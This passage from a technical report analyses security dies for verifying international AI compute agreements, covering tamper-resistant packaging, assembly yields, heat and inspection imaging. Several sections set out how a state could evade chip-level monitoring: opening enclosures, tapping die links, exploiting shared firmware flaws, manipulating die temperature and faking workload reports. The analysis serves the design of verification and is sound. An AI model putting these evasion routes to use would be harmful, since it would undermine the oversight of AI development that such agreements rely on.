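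Deriving the key needs no battery, but it may take seconds, and some attacks require a response within milliseconds. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests using the same sensing circuits to monitor the enclosure while the key is in use and delete the key if they detect tampering. The paper also warns that protection might lapse when the hardware has no power, so the enclosure may need its own power supply, even during shipment. If the compute die depends on keys in the security die, deleting them would also stop the compute die from working.

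How much of the stacked die's advantage would remain? If the prover has to defeat both the enclosure and the link,

cost per chip = cost of opening the enclosure + cost of interfering with the link.

Suppose that interfering with the link costs 1 unit on an interposer and 10 in a face-to-face stack. Without an enclosure, the stack is ten times as expensive to bypass. With an enclosure that costs 100 units to open undetected, the totals are 101 and 110, a difference of about 9 per cent. These numbers are invented, but a strong enclosure would also shrink the stack's relative advantage if the costs were similar.

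A hybrid-bonded stack would regain its security advantage over interposer mounting if the prover found a cheap way through the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne suggest placing the guarantee processor near fragile parts, such as interconnect channels, so that tampering remains difficult after an attacker gets inside. Face-to-face bonding does this by placing the security die against the compute die's wiring.

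It is uncertain whether the enclosure would be that strong. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. But a hardware-security expert quoted in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) said that researchers had defeated every hardware security module they had managed to obtain. The four devices may therefore be publicly unbroken partly because few independent teams have tried. They also give off far less heat than an AI chip, so their enclosures would need substantial changes to hold one.

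An enclosure cannot protect a compute die that was diverted before anyone enclosed it. Petrie and Aarne note that a chip-sized enclosure can go on early in the supply chain, which would shorten the time available for diversion. A larger enclosure around a server or rack is easier to develop, but it goes on later, and opening one gives access to many chips.

### Altering a few chips or thousands

A state that wants to evade a cap on training has to bypass the controls on enough chips to make a difference and hide the tampering on all of them, whereas a thief who wants a model's weights may need to compromise only one chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) argues that physical attacks might require expensive equipment and be difficult to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

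Failed attempts create a further problem for the prover, which must explain the ruined chips. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, obtaining *N* working chips takes about *N*/*s* attempts. To get 10,000 unmonitored chips, a prover would alter about 12,500 chips and ruin 2,500 of them at a success rate of 80 per cent, or alter 20,000 and ruin 10,000 at 50 per cent. It must also keep the altered chips out of any random inspection. Face-to-face bonding could make cheating harder mainly by lowering the success rate, since a mistake at the bond may destroy the compute die.

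If each security die has a different signing key, the prover must steal a separate key for every chip it wants to impersonate, because inspectors would notice the same identity on two chips. But a flaw in firmware that all the dies share might let the prover bypass every chip without opening any package, regardless of where the dies are placed.

The longer the chips stay in service, the more time the prover also has to look for weaknesses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that strengthening security features on an AI chip can mean delaying or replacing the whole chip. This is a greater concern for a face-to-face design, because its two dies have to match.

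The analyses do not establish how much these bypasses would cost a state. Petrie and Aarne believe that state attackers could probably compromise the best current enclosures, but find the extra cost per chip difficult to estimate. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists the security of existing tamper-evident and tamper-responsive methods as an open question. To compare the placements directly, one team could attack both kinds of package, with and without an enclosure, and record the time and equipment needed and the chips lost in each case. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

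## Production experience with testing, sourcing and assembling separate dies

Commercial products are the strongest evidence on separability, because their makers had to get separately made dies tested and assembled at an acceptable cost.

### How manufacturers assemble these packages

For a conventional AI accelerator, a memory company stacks and tests the HBM in its own factory, a foundry such as TSMC makes the compute dies, and a packaging plant then solders both to the interposer. A side-mounted security die could arrive at the packaging plant as one more tested part.

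Hybrid-bonded products add an earlier step, in which one die is bonded to another. *The next frontier* (Swaminathan, 2022) describes AMD's stacked-cache processors, which put a 41 mm² cache die on an 81 mm² processor die. The assembler thins the processor die from the back to expose its TSVs, then bonds the cache die face down onto that surface, a face-to-back arrangement. Two blank pieces of silicon cover the rest of the processor to support the thinned die and conduct heat away.

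AMD's MI300A, which combines CPU and GPU dies, goes further. *Realizing the AMD Exascale Heterogeneous Processor Vision*, by AMD engineers Smith, Loh and colleagues, describes how nine compute dies are hybrid-bonded to four larger input/output dies. These stacks then go onto a silicon interposer with eight HBM stacks. The compute dies receive power and reach memory through the input/output dies below them, so an inline gate would need to be in those lower dies. But they are large and proprietary, whereas a treaty die should be small and open to auditors.

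AMD's 2026 accelerator, the MI455X, is assembled in the same order. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*, four compute dies are bonded to each of two base dies. TSMC's CoWoS-L process then joins the base dies to 12 HBM4 stacks and two input/output dies. CoWoS-L replaces the full silicon interposer with small silicon bridges between neighbouring dies, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive*. A side-mounted security die would probably need its own bridge.

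ServeTheHome adds that Nvidia does not stack its compute dies this way, even in its new Rubin generation. Nvidia would therefore have to add a production step for a bonded security die, but could attach a side-mounted one with a process it already uses.

Face-to-face bonding has a shorter production record. Broadcom (2026) announced in February that it had begun shipping a face-to-face bonded processor to Fujitsu and would ship AI accelerators to other customers from the second half of the year.

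Apple's M5 Pro laptop processor combines features of both placements. TechInsights' *Apple M5 Pro Package Analysis*, based on cross-sections of the chip, found separate CPU and GPU dies side by side on a silicon interposer, with face-to-face hybrid bonds instead of solder. A security die mounted this way could have many more contacts than microbumps allow. But its signals would still have to travel sideways to the compute die, and its surface would have to be as flat and clean as a stacked die's.

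| Product | Hybrid-bonded parts | Manufacturing processes |
|---|---|---|
| AMD stacked cache (2022) | Cache die on the back of a processor die | 7 nm on 7 nm |
| AMD MI300A | Compute dies on input/output dies | 5 nm on 6 nm |
| AMD MI350 series | Compute dies on base dies | 3 nm on 6 nm |
| AMD MI455X (2026) | Compute dies on base dies | 2 nm on 3 nm |
| Apple M5 Pro | CPU and GPU dies on an interposer | 3 nm dies; interposer process not published |

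### What each placement demands of the security die

A side-mounted die needs microbumps that match the pads below it and a link that the compute die can use. For dies from outside vendors, AMD asks for standard interfaces and protocols and supports the UCIe standard. AMD and the vendor still have to plan the die's size, edge connections, wiring, power and cooling together, but each can change the circuits inside its own die without consulting the other.

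The pads on bonded dies must line up across the whole area where the dies connect. AMD designed the processor for a stacked cache from the start. For the MI300A, it adapted a CPU die also used in ordinary servers. Smith and colleagues fitted the new vertical connections into unused gaps in the layout and added circuits that select either the ordinary interface or the stacked one.

This is encouraging for a treaty because it suggests a chip company could add a security interface to an existing design without starting over. But AMD still had to alter the die, and it controlled both sides of the connection, whereas two rival designers would each control only one.

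Hybrid bonding also needs an exceptionally flat, clean surface. For this, TechSearch International (2025) lists a class 100 cleanroom, which allows only about 100 particles of half a micrometre or larger per cubic foot of air, and cutting methods that avoid chipped edges. Solder tolerates more unevenness because it melts and fills small gaps. Whole wafers are easier to clean than dies that have already been cut out, as the security dies normally would be.

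In a face-to-face pair, the assembler also has to thin the die that contains the TSVs. If that is the security die, its factory must be able to make TSVs, and they may have to carry the compute die's power. The vertical connections in the MI300A can deliver more than 1.5 amperes per square millimetre. If the compute die contains the TSVs, its designer must leave room for them. Neither die needs TSVs if the two are mounted on an interposer.

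Size matters less for a side-mounted die than for a stacked one. A 20 mm² security die on top of an 800 mm² compute die would leave 780 mm² uncovered, and an assembler following AMD's approach would have to fill that space with blank silicon. Placing the security die underneath would avoid the blank silicon, but the compute die would then need support and connections around the security die.

### Testing before assembly

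A bad security die can ruin a good compute die, so the manufacturer needs to find it before joining the two. Suppose defects occur at random, with 0.1 per square centimetre. A 20 mm² die would then have a yield, the share of dies that work, of

*e*^(−0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 98 per cent.

If the assembler bonded these security dies untested, about 2 per cent of the compute dies would be joined to a faulty security die. Testing first is clearly worthwhile when the compute die costs far more than the security die.

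Testers touch needle-like probes to contacts on the wafer. *Strategies for Wafer Probe in a Chiplet World* (Slessor and Leong, 2022) points out that the bumps connecting a die to its package have traditionally doubled as these contacts. This works at the wide pitches of ordinary packages but becomes technically difficult at finer ones. A security die may therefore need a few larger pads just for testing, whether it is mounted on an interposer or hybrid-bonded.

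Those pads cause an extra problem for hybrid bonding, because probes leave marks that stick up above the surface. Gao, Fountain and Mirkarimi (2022), in *Mitigating surface damage of probe pads in preparation for direct bonding*, patented a remedy in which the factory tests the die, then adds layers of metal and oxide to restore a flat surface. The die would therefore change after the test, so treaty inspectors would have to observe the extra processing or examine the finished die again.

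Memory companies face a similar problem. Chiu, Guo and colleagues at Micron prefer to build tall HBM stacks from known-good dies, since one bad layer can spoil the whole stack. But they expect great difficulty combining this approach with hybrid bonding. AMD's products show that manufacturers can combine the two in two-layer stacks of logic and cache.

*Hybrid and Fusion Bonding*, from the bonding-equipment maker EVG, describes how the tester records which dies on a wafer work, so that the assembler can select only those. AMD also uses test results to sort dies by electrical performance and decide which ones to package together, according to *Enabling Heterogenous Integration Through Chiplet Architectures* (2024). Treaty inspectors could use similar records to link each security die to a particular compute die. The security die should create its secret key only after testing, because test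 circuits often give access to a chip's internal state.

Testing dies before bonding cannot show whether the bond works. TechSearch International calls for checking the alignment of every die because sampling is not accurate enough, but says current methods are too slow. It also says dies made with different technologies are a particular challenge.

### Dies from other factories and older processes

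HBM is good evidence that a security die made on an older process at a trusted factory would work on an interposer. Memory companies in South Korea and the United States make HBM stacks with their own processes, and TSMC mounts the stacks beside compute dies it makes. Vashistha and colleagues give another example, in which a 14 nm memory die from one foundry shares an interposer with a 22 nm processor from another.

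AMD has hybrid-bonded dies made on different processes, so an older process is not a barrier in itself. The MI300A bonds 5 nm compute dies to 6 nm dies, according to TechInsights' *AMD MI300 Family Adopts 3D Packaging*. The MI350 series put 3 nm compute dies on 6 nm base dies.

However, TSMC makes both dies in all of these AMD stacks, so it can coordinate their pads, surfaces and alignment marks. Bonding a 65 nm security die from another country would be a much bigger step. Its factory might not be able to make TSVs or bond pads. The bonding plant could add the final pad layer, but that would alter the audited die, so both parties would need to supervise the work.

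Sourcing is therefore a stronger reason to choose the interposer than the age of the process. Solder joints and standard links let different factories supply the parts with less coordination. Hybrid bonding might work just as well if one trusted foundry made both dies, but many pairs of rival states would not have a foundry they both trust.

International assembly is already common. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news service, reported in 2023 that the Chinese company Tongfu handled more than 80 per cent of AMD's assembly and testing, but it expected most of the MI300's packaging to stay with TSMC. Chinese and American companies can evidently share this work, but the most advanced steps are concentrated in far fewer places.

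None of these products combines dies from states that distrust each other. AMD and its suppliers all lose money if a package fails, so they have a reason to share test results and fix problems. A state that resented a treaty might supply dies with poor bonding surfaces, delay design changes or blame the security die for every failure. We cannot predict from commercial yields how often assembly would succeed under those conditions.

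The parties also couldn't rely on the market to check the dies. Vashistha and colleagues wrote in 2022 that package makers usually lack the design files and test patterns for dies they buy, and that no independent body existed to validate those dies. A published design would solve much of this problem for the security die, but not for the compute die.

### The cost of a failed assembly step

Assembly losses depend on both the success rate and the value of the parts already in the package. If a step succeeds with probability *y* and each attempt puts parts worth *V* at risk, then

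loss per good unit = *V* × (1 − *y*) / *y*.

At a success rate of 98 per cent, the loss is 2.04 per cent of *V*, assuming that a failure destroys all the parts.

Suppose the compute die costs 100 units, the HBM 300, the interposer and earlier assembly 48, and the security die 2. These invented prices show how much the order of assembly matters.

| When the security die is attached | Value at risk | Loss per good unit at 98% |
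|---|---|---|
| Bonded to a bare compute die | 102 | 2.1 |
| Mounted on the interposer before the memory | 150 | 3.1 |
| Mounted beside the compute die after the memory | 450 | 9.2 |

At equal success rates, adding a side die to a nearly finished package causes more than four times the losses of bonding one to a bare compute die. Adding the die at that later stage would have to succeed more than 99.5 per cent of the time to bring the loss down to 2.1 units.

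Soldering a small die may well be more reliable than hybrid bonding. If bonding succeeded 95 per cent of the time and the late soldering step 99 per cent, the losses would be 5.4 units with bonding and 4.5 with the interposer, making the interposer slightly cheaper. Manufacturers rarely publish the yields needed to tell which method is cheaper in practice. ServeTheHome describes AMD's stacking as a bet that bad bonds will cost less than the defects in larger dies would. If each of the MI455X's eight compute dies bonded successfully only 98 per cent of the time, 85 per cent of packages would have eight good bonds, so AMD probably achieves a higher rate.

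The low loss from early bonding also depends on finding failures early. If 2 per cent of bonds fail and testing catches nine-tenths of those failures before the memory is attached, the loss rises from 2.1 to about 2.8 units per good package. If testing catches none of them, the loss is 9.2 units, the same as for a late side attachment.

A manufacturer would normally try to mount a side die before the expensive memory, or at the same stage. The treaty parties might prefer to mount it last, so that an ordinary factory could assemble most of the package and a jointly supervised one could add the security die. In this example, mounting it last would by itself cost about 2 per cent of the package's value, roughly the most that Petrie and Aarne guess operators would typically accept.

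Unlike commercial manufacturers, the parties would also have to destroy or account for failed packages, because a package with a bad connection to the security die may still contain a usable compute die.

### Replacing a faulty or compromised die

A side-mounted security die attached with solder might be replaceable for a short time. SemiAnalysis' *Advanced Packaging Part 2* explains that after soldering, the assembler cleans away the flux and fills the gap under the die with a supporting material called underfill. Before the underfill goes in, it might be possible to remelt the joints and lift off a faulty die, though the heat could damage neighbouring parts. Removal becomes much harder once the underfill has set.

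A hybrid-bonded die cannot be removed this way, because reheating does not release the fused copper and insulator. If the bond or the security die fails, the assembler will probably have to scrap the compute die too.

The two placements differ much less once a package is in service, because the operator would usually lose the whole package if the security die broke in either one. AMD describes replacement by the tray for servers built around the MI455X, and each tray holds four of these accelerators. A technician can remove a tray and a workshop may be able to replace one accelerator, but replacing a single die inside the package is not a normal repair.

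If 0.5 per cent of security dies failed each year, a fleet of 100,000 packages would lose about 2,500 over five years. If every package had a second security die that could take over, and the two failed independently, the loss would fall to about 60. A spare die would be easier to fit on an interposer than on a compute die. Designers could instead put spare circuits inside one security die, as AMD does when it builds 40 processing units into each MI300A GPU die and uses 38.

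Spare parts do not help if an attacker finds a flaw in their shared design. Firmware updates can fix some flaws, and the die may be able to create a new key if its old one leaks. A serious flaw in the silicon would force the parties to either retire every affected chip or accept weaker verification until replacements arrived.

The treaty parties could correct the security die in later production without redesigning the compute die, provided the connections stayed the same. This is possible even with hybrid bonding. To make the MI300X, AMD bonded GPU dies in place of CPU dies and kept the same design for the dies below. Smith and colleagues had prepared for this by giving the lower dies connections for both types of die. The treaty parties could similarly reserve extra pads for a future security die, although every unused pad would also need auditing.

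## Thermal models and measurements

Almost all the power an AI chip consumes turns into heat, and a security die can block that heat from escaping or add heat of its own. Valamehr and colleagues conceded in 2010 that stacked chips run hotter, but thought more expensive cooling could deal with it. AI accelerators are harder to cool than the processors they had in mind. Thermal engineers have since simulated much hotter stacks and measured the layers inside hybrid-bonded chips. Most of their work concerns large or high-power dies, so it tends to overstate the problem for a small, low-power security die.

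### How heat leaves the package

In an ordinary accelerator package, the compute die lies face down on the interposer, with its transistors at the bottom. Most of the heat rises through the silicon, crosses a soft filler called a thermal interface material, and reaches a metal lid or a liquid-cooled plate. Silicon conducts heat well, so the heat also spreads sideways. A smaller share goes down through the solder joints and the interposer.

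A security die above the compute die adds layers to the main heat path. If the two dies are face to face, the compute die faces upwards, so its heat must also cross its own wiring before it reaches the security die.

If the security die sits below the compute die, the compute die keeps its direct path to the cooler, but its power has to come up through or around the security die. A security die beside the compute die blocks neither heat nor power, but the two share an interposer and usually a lid, so some of the compute die's heat still reaches the security die.

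### A one-dimensional estimate

For heat flowing straight through a flat layer,

temperature rise = heat flux × thickness / conductivity.

An 800 mm² die that gives off 800 W evenly has a heat flux of 1 watt per square millimetre. At that flux, if temperatures are steady, each layer is uniform and all the heat flows straight up, the temperature rise across a layer in degrees equals its thickness in micrometres divided by its conductivity in watts per metre per degree (W/mK).

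| Layer in the heat path | Thickness | Conductivity | Temperature rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | 50 µm | 120 W/mK | 0.4 °C |
| Oxide | 2 µm | 1.4 W/mK | 1.4 °C |
| Solder joints and filler | 20 µm | 1.5 W/mK | 13 °C |

The security die's silicon barely raises the temperature, and a much thinner layer of oxide raises it more. The solder layer adds the most, 13 °C, but only where heat has to cross it, as it would if one die were stacked on another with microbumps. In a side-by-side package, the solder lies under the dies, away from the cooler, so this increase does not apply to the interposer design.

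The solder figure may also be too high. *Beyond HBM-on-GPU* (Chen, Lofrano and colleagues, 2026) models a microbump layer as 13 µm thick with a conductivity of 3.6 W/mK, which gives a rise of 3.6 °C.

Two recent sets of measurements cover hybrid bonds. In *Resolving the "Thermal Labyrinth" inside 3D-IC Stacks* (2026), Guo, He and colleagues ground and polished a face-to-face pair of dies to expose its layers one at a time. They heated each surface with a laser and calculated its thermal conductivity from changes in its reflectivity. The conductivity was 127 W/mK for the silicon and about 1.2 W/mK for the oxide, close to the values in the table. The bond layer, with copper pads about 2 µm apart, had a conductivity of more than 9 W/mK.

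*Thermal and Acoustic Measurements of Hybrid Bonding Stacks* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower thermal conductivities, measured with similar methods on a stack of six dies bonded face to back. The upper pad layer measured 1.76 to 4.34 W/mK and the lower one 1.14 to 1.75 W/mK. Copper covered about 25 per cent of the upper layer and 4 per cent of the lower, so if conductivity were simply proportional to copper coverage, the values would have been about 100 and 20 W/mK. Resistance at the bonding interface explains only a small part of the shortfall. The paper suggests electron scattering inside such tiny pieces of copper may also contribute.

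The disagreement has little practical effect because the two pad layers are only about 1 µm thick in total. Even at the lowest measured values, they would add about 0.7 °C at 1 W/mm².

The ordinary wiring of the two dies is a bigger obstacle to heat flow. Guo and colleagues measured thermal conductivities of only 1 to 3 W/mK in the thin wiring layers. If each die had 5 µm of wiring at 2 W/mK, the temperature would drop by 2.5 °C across each die's wiring. Including the bond and 50 µm of silicon, placing a security die face-to-face above the compute die would make the compute die roughly 6 °C hotter.

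Real chips, however, produce heat unevenly. Guo and colleagues also simulated a two-die stack with a hot spot that covered 1 per cent of the modelled area and produced 10 W/mm², while the surrounding die produced 0.5 W/mm². Replacing the silicon with silicon carbide, which conducts heat better, lowered the peak temperature. Switching from silicon carbide to diamond lowered it by a smaller amount, because the wiring and bond layers were by then the main limit on heat flow. Heat spreads sideways, so hot spots are generally cooler than the one-dimensional formula implies, but a thinned die has less silicon to spread the heat.

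### Simulations of dies stacked on a GPU

Stacking memory on a GPU can make the GPU much hotter, according to a study that imec, a Belgian research institute, presented in December 2025. Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec mitigates thermal bottleneck in 3D HBM-on-GPU architectures* (2025) describes a model with four HBM stacks, each containing 12 memory dies, attached to the top of the GPU with microbumps, and a cooler above them. Under a realistic AI training load, the GPU peaked at 141.7 °C, compared with 69.1 °C with the memory beside it in the same model.

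The researchers lowered the peak temperature to 70.8 °C by merging memory stacks, improving the heat-conducting silicon around them, cooling the package from both sides and slowing the GPU. Halving the GPU's clock speed cut the peak from 120 °C to below 100 °C and slowed training steps by 28 per cent.

A single security die would put far less material in the heat's path than 12 memory dies and their joints. The result would be relevant if the parties wanted to stack the memory, the security die and the GPU in one column. AMD once considered a similar arrangement for a supercomputer, with memory on a GPU on an active interposer. Smith and colleagues write that it would have produced more heat than coolers of the time could remove.

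In a later imec simulation that comes closer to the treaty case, Chen and colleagues stood memory dies on edge above a GPU, with strips of heat-conducting material between them. They then inserted another logic die, bonded face to face with the GPU, to hold memory controllers and a communication network. The peak temperature rose by about 4 °C, from 118.72 °C to 122.63 °C. They attribute the increase to the extra layers in the heat path.

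That is reassuringly close to the rough estimate of 6 °C, but nobody could run the simulated package, because its peak temperature was well above the 95 °C limit for memory dies that *A3D-MoE* (2025) takes from the industry standards body JEDEC. The paper also does not state how much power the added die used. The change in temperature is therefore more informative than the temperatures themselves.

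If the hottest part of a GPU normally runs 60 °C above its coolant, and the security die raises this to 64 °C, the operator could restore the old temperature by supplying coolant that is 4 °C colder or by cutting the GPU's power by about 6 per cent. Power falls roughly with the cube of clock speed if the voltage falls too, so the power cut would slow the GPU by about 2 per cent. Operators would notice that across a large data centre, but it is much less than the slowdown in imec's memory-on-GPU study.

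### Above or below the compute die

The order of the dies in a stack seems to affect temperature more than which way they face. Lofrano, Oprins and colleagues (2025), in *Thermal Impact of BSPDN for 3D Memory on Logic integrantion*, simulated stacks of logic and memory in both orders, face to face and back to face, and found that the facing had a limited effect. The logic die reached its temperature limit first when the memory was on top, and the memory did when the logic was on top.

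*Thermal Insights of 3-D BS-PDN in Cloud Server SoC Using TCAD Modeling* (Kumar, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this for an 80-core server processor. Putting memory on top raised the temperature by about 20.3 °C, or 45.6 per cent, compared with an unstacked chip. With logic on top and a less even spread of power, the increase was about 15 °C, or 22 per cent. These percentages imply that the second comparison started from a hotter chip, so the benefit of putting logic on top was probably larger than 5 °C. Only the stacked versions had their power wiring on the back of the die, so stacking may not account for the whole increase.

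The difference is smaller in other designs. Cadence, which sells chip-design software, describes a stack that ran only 2.7 °C cooler with logic on top than with memory on top.

In AMD's first stacked-cache processors, the cache die sat above the processor die, which AMD had thinned to about 20 µm, according to Chips and Cheese's *AMD’s 9800X3D*. AMD later moved the cache underneath, which it says gives the processor cores direct access to the cooler. TechPowerUp's *AMD Ryzen 7 9800X3D Review* gives the first desktop model with the new order a base clock of 4.7 GHz, 500 MHz more than its predecessor, and a maximum clock of 5.2 GHz, 200 MHz more. The processor cores were also a new design, so cooling may not account for the whole gain, but TechInsights' *AMD Flips 3D V-Cache in New Ryzen 7 9800X3D Champion Gaming CPU* credits the cache's new position with allowing higher clock rates.

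Chips and Cheese report that after the move, the cache die contains extra power distribution for the cores above it, and the processor's link to the rest of the package runs down through it. A security die in the same position would need similar conductors, which auditors would have to check along with the security logic.

Carrying the current looks feasible. At 0.8 volts, a compute die that uses 1 W/mm² needs 1.25 amperes per square millimetre, a little less than the vertical connections in AMD's MI300A can deliver. Hot spots would need more and would have to draw it from the surrounding area. Heat makes this slightly harder because copper's resistance rises with temperature. In the work Cadence describes, accounting for temperature raised the calculated resistance of the power wiring by 2.8 per cent and the voltage drop across it by 4.7 per cent.

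### Fitting a small die onto a large one

The blank silicon around a 20 mm² security die on top of an 800 mm² compute die would mainly carry heat. If moulding resin filled that space instead, a 50 µm layer with an assumed conductivity of 1 W/mK would add 50 °C at a heat flux of 1 W/mm², compared with 0.4 °C for the same thickness of silicon.

Filler silicon would not remove the whole thermal penalty. Bonding a security die face-to-face on top would require the compute die to face upwards, so all 800 mm² of it would have to shed heat through its own wiring. In the earlier estimate, this adds 2.5 °C across the whole compute die, including the 97.5 per cent with no security die above it. Putting the security die underneath avoids this because the compute die can face down as usual. The filler around the security die then need not conduct much heat.

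The gaps between the security die and its filler also affect cooling. Chen and colleagues at imec compared large memory dies with smaller ones separated by moulding material. The gaps raised the peak temperature by 1–2 °C when the strips between the memory dies were silicon, 3–4 °C when they were copper and 5–6 °C when they were diamond. The increase was larger with more conductive strips because the gaps interrupted a better path for spreading heat.

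A designer could limit the temperature rise by placing the security die, and the gaps around it, over a cool part of the compute die. AMD's early cache dies sat over the middle of the processor die, which also held cache. On an AI chip, the equivalent might be a region of internal memory. But this placement could conflict with coverage if the parties want to tap the arithmetic units directly, because the shortest connections to those units lie above the hottest circuits.

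Average temperature can mislead designers when they choose where to place a die. In one imec simulation, rotating the memory stack 90 degrees cooled 55 per cent of the GPU's area but raised its peak temperature from 118.72 °C to 120.75 °C. The peak usually limits how fast the chip can run, so designers would need the compute die's power map to place the security die well, and a prover might regard that map as confidential.

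The security die's own heat depends on its job. A die that signs reports and checks samples might use 2 W, or 0.1 W/mm² over 20 mm², which is a tenth of the power density of the compute die above or below it. A die that gates all the memory traffic in the HBM4 example would use about 13 W to move the data, or 0.65 W/mm² over the same area, and inspecting the data would take additional power. The wide connection that is the strongest reason for hybrid bonding could therefore also create the worst heat problem, and the designer would probably want a larger die to spread the heat.

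Petrie's chiplet would sit under the memory, and *A3D-MoE* notes that a 12-die HBM stack restricts the flow of heat from the logic die at its bottom to the cooler at its top. If each of the 12 joints had the properties of imec's microbump layer, together they would add about 43 °C at 1 W/mm². A chiplet using 5 W under a stack of roughly 100 mm² would produce only 0.05 W/mm², so the joints would add about 2 °C. The chiplet could sample the traffic at that power, but intensive recalculation might overheat the memory.

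Together, these results do not rule out stacking a small security die. Heat is less of a problem if the die uses little power and sits below the compute die. If it has to go on top, it is better to leave the hottest circuits uncovered.

### Keeping the security die reliable

A stacked security die will run at nearly the same temperature as the compute die, however little power it uses. A security die on the interposer may run cooler, but its neighbours will still warm it. *A Review of Multiscale Thermal Modeling in Heterogeneous 3D ICs* (Barua, Udoy and Aziz, 2026) describes heat passing between side-by-side dies through both the interposer and the lid. It cites work by Son and colleagues in which the GPU's heat could be the main source of thermal stress on the HBM beside it. A low-power security die would be in a similar position. Moving it further from the compute die would help, but fast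 links between dies reach less than 2 mm.

Heat makes most electronic parts age faster. Engineers often estimate the effect with the Arrhenius formula,

ageing rate at *T*₂ / ageing rate at *T*₁ = exp[(*E*/*k*)(1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₂)],

where the temperatures are in kelvin, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *E* is the energy barrier for the process that causes the damage. With a commonly assumed barrier of 0.7 electronvolts, a part ages almost seven times as fast at 100 °C as at 70 °C. Going from 90 °C to 94 °C speeds up ageing by about 28 per cent. The real barrier depends on the type of failure, so the parties would have to test the particular memory that stores the die's keys. If a key fades, the security die can no longer sign, and inspectors may find it hard to tell an honest failure from tampering.

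Temperature also changes how fast signals travel, which could disrupt tamper sensors. Monfared and colleagues' method compares tiny signal delays with a trusted reference, so a die that warms up between the two readings might trigger a false alarm. The verifier could take reference readings at several temperatures, or wait to measure until the chip is idle and cool.

Clocks are vulnerable for the same reason. If heat slowed the security die's internal oscillator by 1 per cent, a three-month licence timed by it would last about 22 hours too long. That is tolerable for a licence, but a similar error could matter more in measuring data rates or the duration of a workload. An external quartz clock would be steadier, but the prover could tamper with it more easily.

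The prover controls the workload and the cooling, so it can choose the security die's temperature. It might heat the die to cause errors, or chill it so that memory meant to erase itself keeps data longer. The security die could contain a temperature sensor and stop signing outside a safe range. If the treaty relied on the security die for enforcement, the compute die would have to stop too, and an honest operator with a broken pump would be unable to use its chips until it restored cooling.

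The same sensors could help catch false signals. If a compute die sent a stacked security die a record of light work while training a model, it would still give off the heat of training. The sensors would respond too slowly to follow individual operations, but they might reveal a busy region that the taps showed as idle. This check could expose hidden work but could not confirm reported work, because a compute die cannot do heavy work without producing heat but can easily waste power to look busy. A security die on the interposer would get weaker evidence, since heat from several neighbours would mix before reaching it.

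## Imaging and teardown evidence on inspecting the security die

The treaty parties would audit the security die's design files, so an inspector has to establish that the manufactured silicon matches them. Brand names and part numbers are poor evidence of a match. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, Huang (2023) describes opening microSD cards sold as the same product under the same brand and finding that their internal construction varied widely.

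*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the work into comparing the physical die with its layout (the drawing that defines every shape the factory prints) and comparing the layout with the circuit that the auditors approved. Engineers can make the second comparison on computers, either by tracing the circuit from the layout or by rerunning the software that generated the layout. A rerun may not reproduce the layout exactly. For a leading-edge chip, the software can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores, though a small security die should need far fewer.

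The first comparison requires images of the die, and the die's placement affects how inspectors can get them. Inspectors may also have to scan the permanent memory that holds the die's first start-up code, because malicious code could report false information about itself. They also need to know that the die's connections lead where the parties agreed, which images of the security die alone cannot show.

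### Infrared light through the back of the die

Silicon blocks visible light but becomes transparent at wavelengths between about 1,000 and 1,100 nm. Huang removed the infrared filter from a digital camera, lit chips with 1,070 nm LEDs and photographed the light that reflected off the metal nearest the transistors. The chips were mounted face down on circuit boards, so he could photograph them through their backs without removing or damaging them.

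His sharpest image, of a chip made in a 55 nm process, had a resolution of about 1.13 µm per pixel, near the limit for that wavelength. It shows memory blocks, the large transistors that drive the chip's contacts, and the texture of the logic. A single logic gate would cover only a few pixels. *Rapid mapping of digital integrated circuit logic gates via multi-spectral backside imaging* describes improving the resolution by placing a silicon hemisphere against the back of the chip as a lens. The 2016 method is meant to identify individual gates, but the lens has to touch bare silicon.

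Huang proposes catching smaller alterations by combining the image with a self-test. The die computes a checksum from both normal operating data and test data, so a hidden circuit that fakes the checksum must store all that data too. He estimates that in a 28 nm process, storing a few bits would require several square micrometres of circuitry, enough to change the reflected light. This is a rough calculation, not an experimental result, and he adds that designers may need further tests to stop an attacker from scattering the circuit thinly across the die.

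How much of this an inspector could use on a finished package depends on which way the security die faces and what covers it.

| Position of the security die | Infrared view with the lid off | What a teardown has to get through |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the compute die | Transistors and lowest wiring | Solder joints, to lift the die off |
| Face to face, on top of the compute die | Transistors and lowest wiring | The back of the security die |
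| Face to face, beneath the compute die | None | The compute die or the interposer |
| Beneath a memory stack | None | The memory stack or the interposer |

A die on an interposer lies face down, which hides its upper wiring and microbumps. Its back faces the lid and gives a good infrared view once the inspector has removed the lid and the soft filler. A security die bonded on top of the compute die offers much the same view because its back also faces up. Thinning the die also helps. According to Huang, about 10 per cent of 1,000 nm light passes through 0.3 mm of silicon, which implies that about two-thirds would pass through 50 µm.

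If the security die is underneath the compute die, it can't be photographed after assembly because the compute die's metal wiring blocks the light. The thermal evidence favours this position, so the parties would have to choose between keeping the compute die cooler and being able to photograph the security die.

Tamper protection interferes with inspection in a similar way in both placements. A metal mesh over the back of the die stops both attackers and inspectors from reading its circuits with light. Huang acknowledges that most makers of security chips put tamper resistance ahead of inspection, and he designed his method for people who guard their own keys. A treaty die has to resist tampering by its owner and still let inspectors examine it, so the parties would probably have to take the infrared images before adding the mesh or enclosure.

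### X-ray images of the wiring

X-ray ptychography can reveal much finer detail. A narrow X-ray beam scans the sample in overlapping spots while a detector records how the beam scatters, and a computer reconstructs an image from the patterns. Repeating this from many angles produces a three-dimensional map.

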